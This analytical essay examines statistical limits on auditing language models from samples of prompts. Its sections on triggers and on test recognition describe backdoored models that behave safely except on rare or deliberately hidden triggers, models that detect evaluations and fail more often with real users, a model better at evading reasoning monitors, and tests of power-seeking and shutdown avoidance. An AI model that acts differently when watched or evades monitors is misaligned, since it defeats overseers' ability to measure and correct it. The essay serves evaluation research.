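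The measured gain for stronger models was 12.6% with 50 items, about as much as testing 15 more items would give, but only 2.3% with 200 items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that testing more random items can be a competitive alternative. In their averaged results, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while the best regression had 2.7 with 50. These results don't support their further claim that a plain average with twice the data beats every method, even among similar models.

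### Ranking models with very small tests

Many evaluations only need to show which of two models is better. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a shortened benchmark to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. The study used results from hundreds of models on four benchmarks.

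With ten items, no method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Careful selection still helped at this size. On the older MMLU benchmark, a method related to GP-IRT reduced the required gap from 20 points with random items to 12.5. At around 250 items, random selection was competitive, and every method could separate models about 2 points apart.

Models being compared often have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each. About half of all pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, too little for any method to rank them reliably with 25 items. Even with 1,000 items, most methods couldn't reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points.

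Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention two methods of choosing items from 2026. DISCO picks the items on which earlier models disagree most. EssenceBench makes benchmarks up to 20 times smaller with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good sets of items. Choosing by disagreement makes sense for ranking models, because an item that every model gets right doesn't help tell them apart. But in a safety test, it would leave out the prompts that every earlier model handled well, as QR pivoting would.

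### Capability and conduct

Nearly all of this evidence is about what models can do, but an auditor also wants to predict how they behave, such as whether they help with dangerous requests or cheat on tasks. Capability scores tend to rise together because stronger models do better at almost everything. Behavior depends more on what developers train a model to do, and developers can change how a model responds to one kind of request without much effect on how it responds to others.

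The BenchPress data are a reason to be cautious about predicting safety scores from other benchmarks. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97, although some rest on as few as five models. The lowest was 0.62, between a safety suite and a coding test, which explains only 38% of the variation. One suite can't show whether safety scores in general have low rank, and different safety tests might still predict each other well.

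Other evidence is mixed. The system-prompt experiments described earlier found that much of the change in models' refusals came from a single shifting threshold, which suggests at least one common factor. But in Anthropic's results for long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance, and one overall safety factor could not produce both changes. A model's developer might also affect its conduct more than its capability. Removing other models by the same developer had no clear effect on BenchPress's predictions, but it could affect predictions for a table of safety scores.

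Researchers could give the same safety tests to many models under the same conditions, hide some of the scores, and check which rank predicts them best. They should compare the error of these predictions with the error from guessing each test's average, because guessing the average also gives a low error when all the models score about the same.

Even if safety scores have low rank, predicting rare failures requires much greater accuracy. A median error of 4.6 points is useless for a failure rate below 1%, because always guessing zero would be off by less than one point. BenchPress's errors would probably be smaller in points at such low rates, because it works with log-odds. But predictions of rare failures should be judged by the ratio between the predicted and true rates, and failure rates can vary greatly between models. In Gray Swan's tracker, for example, the odds of cheating are about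 200 times higher for the model that cheats most than for the one that cheats least.

On capability benchmarks, BenchPress has roughly half the error of guessing the average. If it also halved the error in log-odds for a kind of failure where models' odds typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, its predictions would still typically be off by a factor of about three. When it predicted a failure rate of 0.5%, the true rate could easily be 0.16% or 1.6%.

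The past scores would also be unreliable. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a 200-prompt test without a single failure. Its measured failure rate would then be zero, which has no finite log-odds. BenchPress moves such scores slightly away from zero, but at low failure rates the size of that adjustment matters. Replacing zero with 0.01% instead of 0.1% makes the odds of failure ten times smaller.

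## Rare failures and models that behave differently under test

A rare failure can matter more than everything else in an audit, and it may resemble nothing the auditor has tested. Such failures cast doubt on the premise that a small average error is what the audit needs (premise 5 of the argument for audits). Some also cast doubt on the premise that the behaviour function stays the same whether or not someone is testing the model (premise 1).

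### A small average error

Suppose users can send a million different prompts. The model fails on 6% of tries when a prompt is framed as fiction and on 2% when it isn't, except for 100 prompts about one event, where it always fails. An auditor who reconstructs the broad pattern perfectly but misses the exceptions will predict the right failure rate for 999,900 prompts and a rate at least 94 percentage points too low for the other 100. The root-mean-square error over all the prompts is only about 1 point. If the 100 prompts ask for help with an attack and the other failures are trivial, the predictions are far too low for every prompt where failure matters.

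That 1-point figure weights every prompt equally. If the 100 prompts made up 10% of real traffic, the root-mean-square error over all of that traffic would be about 30 points.

The average error would have to be extremely small to rule out a large error on any prompt. If one of a million prompts is off by 10 points and the rest are exact, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01 points, so the auditor would have to get below that. With pass-or-fail grades, a 5% failure rate and ten weights whose positions the auditor already knows, least squares needs about 48 million probes, or 48 for every prompt. This calculation also assumes that ten weights describe the behaviour completely, which isn't true of a model with 100 exceptions.

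### A trigger that testers rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an auditor can be about a model with a trigger. The trigger appears in an evaluation prompt with probability ε and in a deployment prompt with a larger probability δ. Without it, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Such a trigger can exist without anyone having hidden it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

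If the auditor draws m prompts independently from the evaluation distribution, the chance that none contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−mε). Setting this equal to η, the risk of missing the trigger that the auditor is willing to accept, gives

m = ln(1/η)/ε.

For η = 5%, this is the 3/m rule solved for m, so finding a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of a million takes about 3 million probes. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases that figure to 4.6 million. A trigger ten times rarer takes 30 million probes at 95% confidence.

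To see what a missed trigger does to the auditor's estimate, compare a safe model with one that has the trigger. Give every answer a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let L be the difference in average loss between trigger prompts and ordinary prompts. In deployment, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δL. But with probability (1 − ε)^m, no probe contains the trigger. The auditor then sees the same answers from both models and has to give both the same estimate, which can't be close to two values that far apart. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the models, the expected error is at least

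(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With ε = 10^−5, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 10,000, the chance of never meeting the trigger is about 0.905 and δL/4 is 0.025, so the error is at least their product, about 0.023. If only harmful answers count as a loss, the safe model never fails in deployment and the other fails 10% of the time. The auditor's estimate is then off by at least about 2.3 percentage points for one of them.

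Whenever both models give the same answers, the auditor's errors on the two models add up to at least δL, so the larger expected error is at least δL(1 − ε)^m/2, or 0.045. This bound probably understates the error in practice, because an auditor could get close to it only by reporting a failure rate of about 5%. An auditor who saw no failures would more likely report zero, which is 10 points too low for the model with the trigger.

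With 300,000 probes, Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.001 because the auditor has probably encountered the trigger. Srivastava remarks that the plain average of the grades becomes accurate once m reaches the order of 1/ε. But this average approaches the failure rate in the evaluation mix, which is 0.001% in the example, while the deployment rate is 10%.

The large error therefore comes mainly from the difference between the two mixes. If the trigger were as rare in deployment as in the evaluation, δ would also be 10^−5 and the bound would be about two in a million.

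### Choosing each prompt after seeing the last answer

People who search for failures look at what the model just did and follow it up. For an auditor who works this way, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible prompt and makes those with a number below ε the trigger prompts. The trigger prompts have nothing in common, and earlier answers don't help the auditor find the rest. Each new prompt has probability ε of being a trigger prompt, however the auditor chooses it, so the probability of finding one with m prompts is at most mε.

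Random placement also limits the harm the trigger can do. On average, the trigger prompts make up the same share ε of any mix of prompts, including those in real use. With ε = 10^−5, the model fails on about one request in 100,000, and an auditor who reports a failure rate of zero is off by only 0.001 percentage points. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make the trigger much more common in deployment than in testing. The adaptive bound shows that a trigger without structure is hard to find, but it doesn't by itself show that an auditor who searches hard can miss a large risk.

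A trigger can be much more common in deployment than in testing only if some feature, such as snow or toxic language, distinguishes deployment prompts from test prompts. An auditor who guesses the feature can test for it directly. Deliberately hidden triggers are harder to find. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a party with secret information can make a harmful behaviour common in deployment while no evaluator with realistic computing power can detect it through queries alone.

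### Detectors inside the model

Srivastava also considers an auditor with white-box access and a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. The detector's quality γ is the share of active cases it catches plus the share of inactive cases it passes, minus 1. Guessing gives γ = 0 and a perfect detector has γ = 1. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε_R, with a risk η of missing that accuracy, the theorem asks for

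18 ln(12/η)/(γ²ε_R²)

prompts from deployment and as many from the evaluation mix. For a detector that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, an accuracy of 2 percentage points and η = 5%, that is about 385,000 of each.

The trigger's rarity ε doesn't appear in this formula, but the theorem assumes that the auditor already has a sample of deployment prompts. Such an auditor could get the same guarantee without white-box access by grading the model's answers to about 4,600 of those prompts and averaging the grades.

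The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows the detector's accuracy, but measuring how many active cases it catches requires examples of the trigger. One step of the proof does not hold in general. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 on every kind of prompt, and the detector catches 80% of active cases and passes 99% of inactive ones. The theorem's correction for detector errors then gives a loss of 0.62 for trigger prompts and 0.38 for the rest, when both should be 0.5.

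### Forecasting from near misses

There is also evidence that auditors can forecast some rare failures before seeing any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pass-or-fail grade discards information. A model may refuse two prompts when an auditor tries each once, even though one has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance. The paper calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability* and uses the highest values in a small evaluation to predict the highest value in a large deployment.

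The method relies on *extreme-value theory*, which describes the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the share of cases above a level falls exponentially as the level rises. They apply this to the score −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability:

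1. Measure p for each of m evaluation prompts and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The i-th highest marks the level that a share of roughly i/m of prompts reaches.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n deployment prompts.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds.

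| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.7 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.8 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.2 | 0.065 |

An auditor who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. Under the forecast, though, the worst prompt out of a million would cause a failure about one time in 15.

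Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power of the amount of computation. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They then used small samples of the prompts, usually 100 to 1,000, to forecast three quantities for sets up to about a thousand times larger. Their main method fitted a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

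The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a forecast was typically too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | over 300 |

A factor of 50 is large, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and forecasts of the highest one were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. About 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% when the team used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000. Underestimates are usually the worse mistake in a safety decision, and the line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

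Even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, the chance that at least one will can be high. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one will do so 63% of the time.

The team also ran a smaller test closer to real misuse, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of information. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 points on average, but they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

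In another test, the team wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In evaluations where no system prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by 14 points on average, and the bell curve's by 18. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does when it can act.

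Forecasts for a service with billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further than these tests did. Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens when the distributions differ.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the straight line. The first is that the top of the score distribution stays close to exponential out to the size of the deployment. The second is that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. If the scores follow a bell curve, for instance, the true line bends and the forecast tends to be too high. The forecast can be far too low if the evaluation lacks a dangerous kind of prompt that appears in deployment.

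One test of the method used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. It forecast the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the method used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

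Jones and colleagues may have got better results because their prompts were similar to one another. For each substance, they had one model write all the prompts from the same instructions. Real users send many kinds of prompts, some of them rare.

Schwarzer and Niekum describe a case where one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. An evaluation of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, forecasts based on common prompts cannot work.

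Srivastava's bound and the successful forecasts are therefore compatible. The bound assumes that a model with a trigger looks perfectly safe on every other prompt, while forecasting needs near misses that get gradually closer to failure. Real models can have both kinds of failure, and fitting a straight line to ten near misses can't rule out a trigger elsewhere.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model hadn't trained on. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

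They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. The mock deployments must also contain the rare kinds of prompt, so the method offers little help with a trigger that nobody has sampled.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasting requires an estimate of each prompt's elicitation probability, and a hundred tries per prompt can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by reading the probability of one fixed answer directly from the model, but a harmful answer can take many forms.

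Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

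To avoid so much sampling, they used *importance sampling*. They added a vector to the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered model, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimated probability is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the prompt.

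Angell and colleagues then combined the estimates with extreme-value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't tested. Their method requires white-box access. They also found that harmless rewording can change a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is accurate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare a severe behaviour is in stages, using only black-box access. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the most severe results, generate variations that meet the same severity cutoff, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the top 10% and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They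 tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers, and ten of those models for repetitive answers as well. Estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

Those probabilities apply to strings of tokens assembled by a random process, and Eshra and colleagues say they aren't estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. The method also depends on severity rising gradually. Answer length can rise this way, but a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears shows no gradual increase for the search to follow.

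### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same request from a user. There has been evidence against this since at least October 2025, when *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, according to its system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it.

Newer models also show signs of recognising tests. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported increased signs of evaluation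 awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and another, that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the opening section is stronger evidence on this point because it concerns the model's choices as well as its awareness. Recognising a test could make a model more cautious or less cautious, since it might take more risks if it believes the situation is fictional.

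Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and on 2% of the others. It classifies 40% of the auditor's prompts as tests, but only 1% of users' prompts. The auditor then measures a failure rate of 1.24%, while users experience 1.98%. If the model instead classifies 99% of the auditor's prompts as tests, the measured rate falls to 0.12%. Testing more prompts would not close the gap between the measured rate and the rate users experience.

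The same thing happens to a sparse reconstruction. In the equation y = Ax + z, the readings y come from the weights x that describe the model under test, and the error bound limits only the reconstruction's distance from those weights. The distance between those weights and the ones that describe the model in use doesn't depend on m, so premise 1 fails however many probes the auditor runs and however sparse the behaviour is.

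If every probe looks like a test, the auditor can't estimate how looking like a test changes the model's behaviour, just as nobody could measure the effect of language by testing only in English. This is true even if "looks like a test" is treated as one more feature of the prompt, which would save the premise of a fixed behaviour function by giving it different values for prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, with ε = 0 and δ close to 1. The factor (1 − ε)^m then equals 1 for every m, and the bound on the error stays at δL/4.

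The auditor could look separately at the probes the model doesn't recognise as tests. In the example with 40% recognition, the failure rate among these is 2%, almost exactly what users experience. This works only if the auditor can tell which probes the model recognised, and the model's written reasoning may not mention that it recognised a test. The unrecognised probes also have to be typical of the rest. If the model recognises the most dangerous requests most easily, the others will be milder and the estimate will be too low. When the model recognises 99% of probes, only about 10 out of 1,000 remain, which is far too few to measure a failure rate of 2%.

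## Checking a reconstruction without testing everything

The error bound for sparse recovery depends on the best k-term error, which an auditor can't calculate without knowing the whole behaviour function. The theorems assume this error is small. Instead of relying on this assumption, an auditor can hold out some probes, reconstruct the behaviour function from the rest, and check how well the reconstruction predicts the held-out results.

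### Held-out measurements

In *Compressed Sensing with Cross Validation*, Ward (2008) works out this check for mixed measurements. The experimenter uses one group of measurements to compute several candidate reconstructions, for example with different guesses for k, then compares each candidate's predictions with the actual readings from a second, *held-out* group.

The difference between the two readings is itself a measurement, of the error x − x̂. If the multipliers are random draws from a bell curve or random signs, suitably scaled, the sum of the squared differences is on average equal to the squared length of the error. Ward proves that

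r ≥ 8 ln(p/2ξ)/ε²

held-out measurements are enough to estimate the errors of p candidates, where ε sets the accuracy and ξ is the risk that any of the estimates falls outside its limits. For ten candidates, ε = 1/4 and a 5% risk, that is 590 measurements. Each true error then lies between 0.8 and 1.33 times its estimate. A thousand candidates take 1,179 measurements, and the number of unknowns doesn't matter at all. Ward also proposes reserving only about 4 log p measurements, or 28 for a thousand candidates, which would give much rougher estimates.

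The check also tests the sparsity assumption. With these random multipliers, the reconstruction's error is usually at most a constant times the error of the best k-term approximation. A large held-out error therefore means k terms in this basis describe the signal poorly. *Cross Validation in Compressive Sensing and its Application of OMP-CV Algorithm* (2016) derives an interval for the error from the same differences, and holding out more measurements narrows the interval.

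The held-out measurements must play no part in the reconstruction. Without noise, ℓ1 minimisation exactly reproduces every measurement it used, so comparing the reconstruction with those measurements shows no difference, however wrong the reconstruction is. An auditor who adjusts the reconstruction after seeing the held-out measurements needs new ones to check the new version.

### 300 held-out prompts and no misses

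Ward's guarantee relies on mixed measurements, which pick up part of any error wherever it lies. Testing a held-out prompt shows the error only at that prompt. Averaging over many held-out prompts still estimates the average error, but the sample can easily miss an error that affects only a few prompts.

Suppose an auditor predicts which prompts a model will refuse, tests the predictions on 300 new prompts drawn at random from the evaluation distribution, and finds that all of them are right. By the 3/m rule, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the predictions are wrong for less than 1% of that distribution.

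| Share of prompts with a wrong prediction | Chance of no misses in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

If the distribution has a million equally likely prompts, almost 10,000 predictions could still be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones. The result doesn't establish that the prediction for any particular untested prompt is correct. If one particular prediction is wrong, a test of 300 random prompts has a 0.03% chance of including that prompt.

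The 1% limit applies only to the distribution the prompts were sampled from. Held-out prompts don't help with a model that detects tests, since it can detect these too.

A clean result also doesn't show that the behaviour is sparse. If a model complies with one harmful prompt in 1,000, the prediction "it always refuses" has a 74% chance of passing the same test. The auditor should therefore compare the reconstruction with a simple guess, as with predicted benchmark scores.

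Pass-or-fail grades make the check harder when the auditor predicts probabilities. At a 5% failure rate, a single grade has about 22 points of noise, enough to hide a 2-point error in the reconstruction. One remedy is to try each held-out prompt twice, subtract the predicted probability from both grades, and multiply the two differences. Because the randomness in the two tries is independent, it averages out across prompts and leaves the squared error of the prediction. Measuring a typical error of 2 points with reasonable precision would still take about 56,000 prompts, each tried twice.

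### Estimating sparsity directly

It is also possible to estimate how sparse a signal is without reconstructing it. Counting the non-zero weights wouldn't be useful, because real signals rarely contain exact zeros. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, uses the *numerical sparsity*

s(x) = ‖x‖₁²/‖x‖₂²,

which equals k for a signal with k equal weights and is never larger than the number of non-zero weights. A signal with ten weights of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.001 has 1,010 non-zero weights but a numerical sparsity of only 12.1.

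Lopes estimates the two norms from separate sets of random measurements. For ‖x‖₁, the multipliers come from the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and the median size of the readings estimates the sum of the absolute weights. For ‖x‖₂², the multipliers come from a normal distribution, and the average squared reading gives the estimate. With 500 noiseless measurements of each kind, the estimated sparsity has about a 95% chance of lying between 0.62 and 1.55 times the true value, regardless of the number of unknowns.

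In a simulation, Lopes used the estimate to decide how many measurements to take of three signals with 10,000 entries each. The signals had numerical sparsities of 823, 58 and 11, and Lopes took 4,108, 590 and 150 measurements, respectively. All three reconstructions closely resembled the originals.

An auditor can't easily copy this method, because prompts don't supply Cauchy multipliers. In a Fourier-type basis, the average squared reading at random prompts estimates the sum of the squared weights, but no equally simple average gives the sum of their absolute values. Suppose a model fails on exactly half of a million prompts. The numerical sparsity is 2 if the failures depend on a single feature and about 319,000 if they are scattered at random, but about half of the auditor's random probes fail in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to find the feature and check it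 on held-out prompts.

The guarantee also requires random measurements. Lopes proves that for any fixed set of measurements and any signal, another signal gives the same readings but is far from sparse. With 1,000 measurements of a million unknowns, a signal with one non-zero entry shares its readings with a signal whose numerical sparsity is at least 7,200. A later paper, *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015), extends the method to a wider family of sparsity measures and finds that, for many of them, fixed measurements can leave an error about as large as the value being estimated.

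### Errors that leave no trace

The two signals in Lopes's proof differ by something in the null space of the measurements. For an auditor who has tested 1,000 of a million prompts, the null space has 999,000 dimensions, one for each untested prompt. Testing 300 held-out prompts reduces that to 998,700. A signal that fits all the data will still fit after any change within this space. The null space property rules out these alternative signals only when the true signal is sparse, which is the assumption the auditor wanted to check.

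Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, study the consequences for images reconstructed from incomplete measurements ("kernel" is another name for the null space). Suppose two brain scans are identical except for a small detail that barely affects the measurements. A reconstruction method will then either draw the detail in both scans or omit it from both, so it will get one of them wrong.

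In one demonstration, researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct brain images containing artificial details from 20% of the Fourier readings. The network accurately reconstructed a brain image containing a small Mickey Mouse figure. When given readings of the same brain without the figure, it drew the figure anyway. It did not add a second artificial detail, a thumb, to the image that lacked it.

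The result applies to any reconstruction method, including sparse recovery, and even to methods that barely react to noise. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method with small errors on a finite set of images, such as a training set, will invent details on infinitely many larger sets that contain those images. They also prove that methods without this fault exist if one knows the set of possible images. Similarly, an audit method based on earlier models could predict that a new model has one of their failures when it doesn't.

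Average quality measures often fail to reveal invented details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI-assisted MRI in which 94.5% of the accelerated scans had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% had new artefacts, some of which could pass for signs of disease.

These errors can't be detected from the data, but Iagaru and colleagues give a way to estimate how large they can be. They collect realistic signals that all fit the same readings and measure the distance between the two most different ones. Any reconstruction from those readings must be at least half that distance from one of the two.

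An auditor could try this with earlier models by looking for pairs whose grades agree on every tested prompt. If two such models fail on 1% and 31% of medical prompts, any estimate based on the tested prompts must be off by at least 15 points for at least one of them. A small collection of models can only understate the problem, because it may not contain the most different pair.

### Answers linked by known rules

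Sometimes the correct answers to different prompts are related in a known way. *Relational Response Fields* (Song, August 2026) uses such relations to apply sparse recovery to black-box language models. One set of prompts asks for 909 + 770, the same sum in different words, three times the sum, and the sum minus 23. After the third answer is divided by 3 and 23 is added to the fourth, all four should equal 1,679.

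The unknown signal here is the list of errors in the model's answers, which is sparse if only a few answers are wrong. Each measurement is the mismatch between two linked answers, so it mixes their errors. An auditor can't normally get mixed measurements from prompts. The model still has to answer every prompt first, so the method reduces the work of verifying answers but not the number of prompts.

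Suppose four answers should be equal and the model gives 42, 42, 47 and 42. If at most one answer is wrong, it must be the third. But if the right answer is 17 and the model gives 19 every time, the answers all match. To detect such a shared error, the method needs *anchors*, which are answers or constraints verified independently, for instance by running a program or asking a person.

Let D be the table that turns a list of errors into mismatches between linked answers, and let A do the same for the anchors. Song defines the *margin* for at most k wrong answers as

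γ_k = min √(‖Dh‖₂² + ‖Ah‖₂²)/‖h‖₂,

where the minimum is over all non-zero lists h that affect at most 2k answers. The definition uses 2k because two explanations with k wrong answers each can differ in up to 2k places. If two linked answers are 17 and 19, for example, either could be the wrong one. The two explanations differ by an equal shift in both answers, which the relation can't detect, so γ₁ = 0. Verifying the first answer raises the margin to 0.618 and settles the matter.

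The margin is positive exactly when the relations and anchors can distinguish every possible set of up to k errors. If the total noise in the readings is at most ε, a method that looks for k errors consistent with the readings is off by at most 2ε/γ_k. Song proves that no method can improve on this dependence in the worst case. The margin resembles the lower half of the restricted isometry condition and is similarly hard to compute. Song checked every possible set of answers to calculate it exactly, which means checking 2,516 sets for 16 answers and k = 2 but becomes impractical for large collections. A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that ℓ1 minimisation will find the errors. That requires a version of the null space property.

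### Simulated errors and real ones

Song first tested the theory on simulated answers:

- **Shared errors.** When all the answers shared a consistent error, the mismatch was 2.5 × 10^−16, which is no more than rounding error. The distance from the truth was 0.877.
- **Anchors.** In a test with six separate pairs of linked answers, γ₁ stayed at zero until every pair had an anchor. It then rose to 0.524, and exact recovery became possible.
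- **Duplicate relations.** Repeating each relation up to 16 times left γ₂ at 0.309. This follows from the definition, because Song divides a relation's weight among its copies.

The next test used real wrong answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) on short arithmetic problems and small Python functions. Song combined three correct responses with one wrong response from the same model, then tried to repair the error using ten different arrangements of relations and anchors. The table combines the results of 269 replays for six of the arrangements.

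| Links among the four answers | Anchor | γ₁ | Repaired exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | None | 0 | 25% |
| Two separate pairs | None | 0 | 51% |
| Three linked, one isolated | None | 0 | 78% |
| Three linked, one isolated | On one of the three | 0 | 78% |
| Three linked, one isolated | On the isolated answer | 1.00 | 100% |
| One linked to each of the others | None | 0.77 | 100% |

An anchor helped only when placed on the isolated answer, where it made every repair succeed. An anchor on one of the three linked answers added nothing, because those answers could already be used to correct one another.

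The rank correlation between margin and repair accuracy was 0.449 (95% interval 0.417 to 0.481), and it was 0.451 with two larger Qwen models added. Every arrangement with a positive margin repaired all errors, so the correlation reflects only the difference between zero and positive margins. The theorem guarantees that difference for noiseless answers with a single error, and the replays met both conditions by design. The replays therefore confirm that the method handles real wrong answers, but not that real sets of answers meet its assumptions.

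At least one of the four linked original answers was correct for only 23% of the arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38% with Phi-3-mini. Taking the most common of the four answers was slightly less accurate than using the first alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, at least one answer was correct for 92% of the problems, and the most common answer was slightly more accurate than the first.

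Safety questions rarely come with exact rules like those of arithmetic. An auditor could require a model to refuse every rewording of a dangerous request, but a consistency check would miss a model that complies with all of them. Such checks may be more useful for finding an automated grader's mistakes. The grader should give reworded versions of the same answer the same grade, and comparing some of its grades with human labels could catch a harm that it overlooks every time.

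### Failure types that nobody has seen

An auditor may also want to know how many failures are of a kind that hasn't turned up yet. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next sample belongs to a type that hasn't appeared yet. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is the share of samples whose type has occurred exactly once. Good published this estimate in 1953, and *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) recounts that it came out of work with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

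The reasoning is similar to that for held-out measurements. If an auditor sets aside one sample, its type is missing from the rest only if that type occurred once in the whole set. The fraction of samples for which this is true estimates the chance that the next sample will be of a new type. For example, if an auditor runs 10,000 independent probes, sorts the failures into types, and finds 12 types that occurred once, the chance that the next probe reveals a new type of failure is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

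The 3/m rule can't replace this estimate, because the sample determines which types are unseen. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of failure and the auditor observes 1,000 failures. Each type has a 37% chance of not appearing, so about 37% of future failures will be of a type the auditor hasn't seen. About 368 types will have occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is also about 37%.

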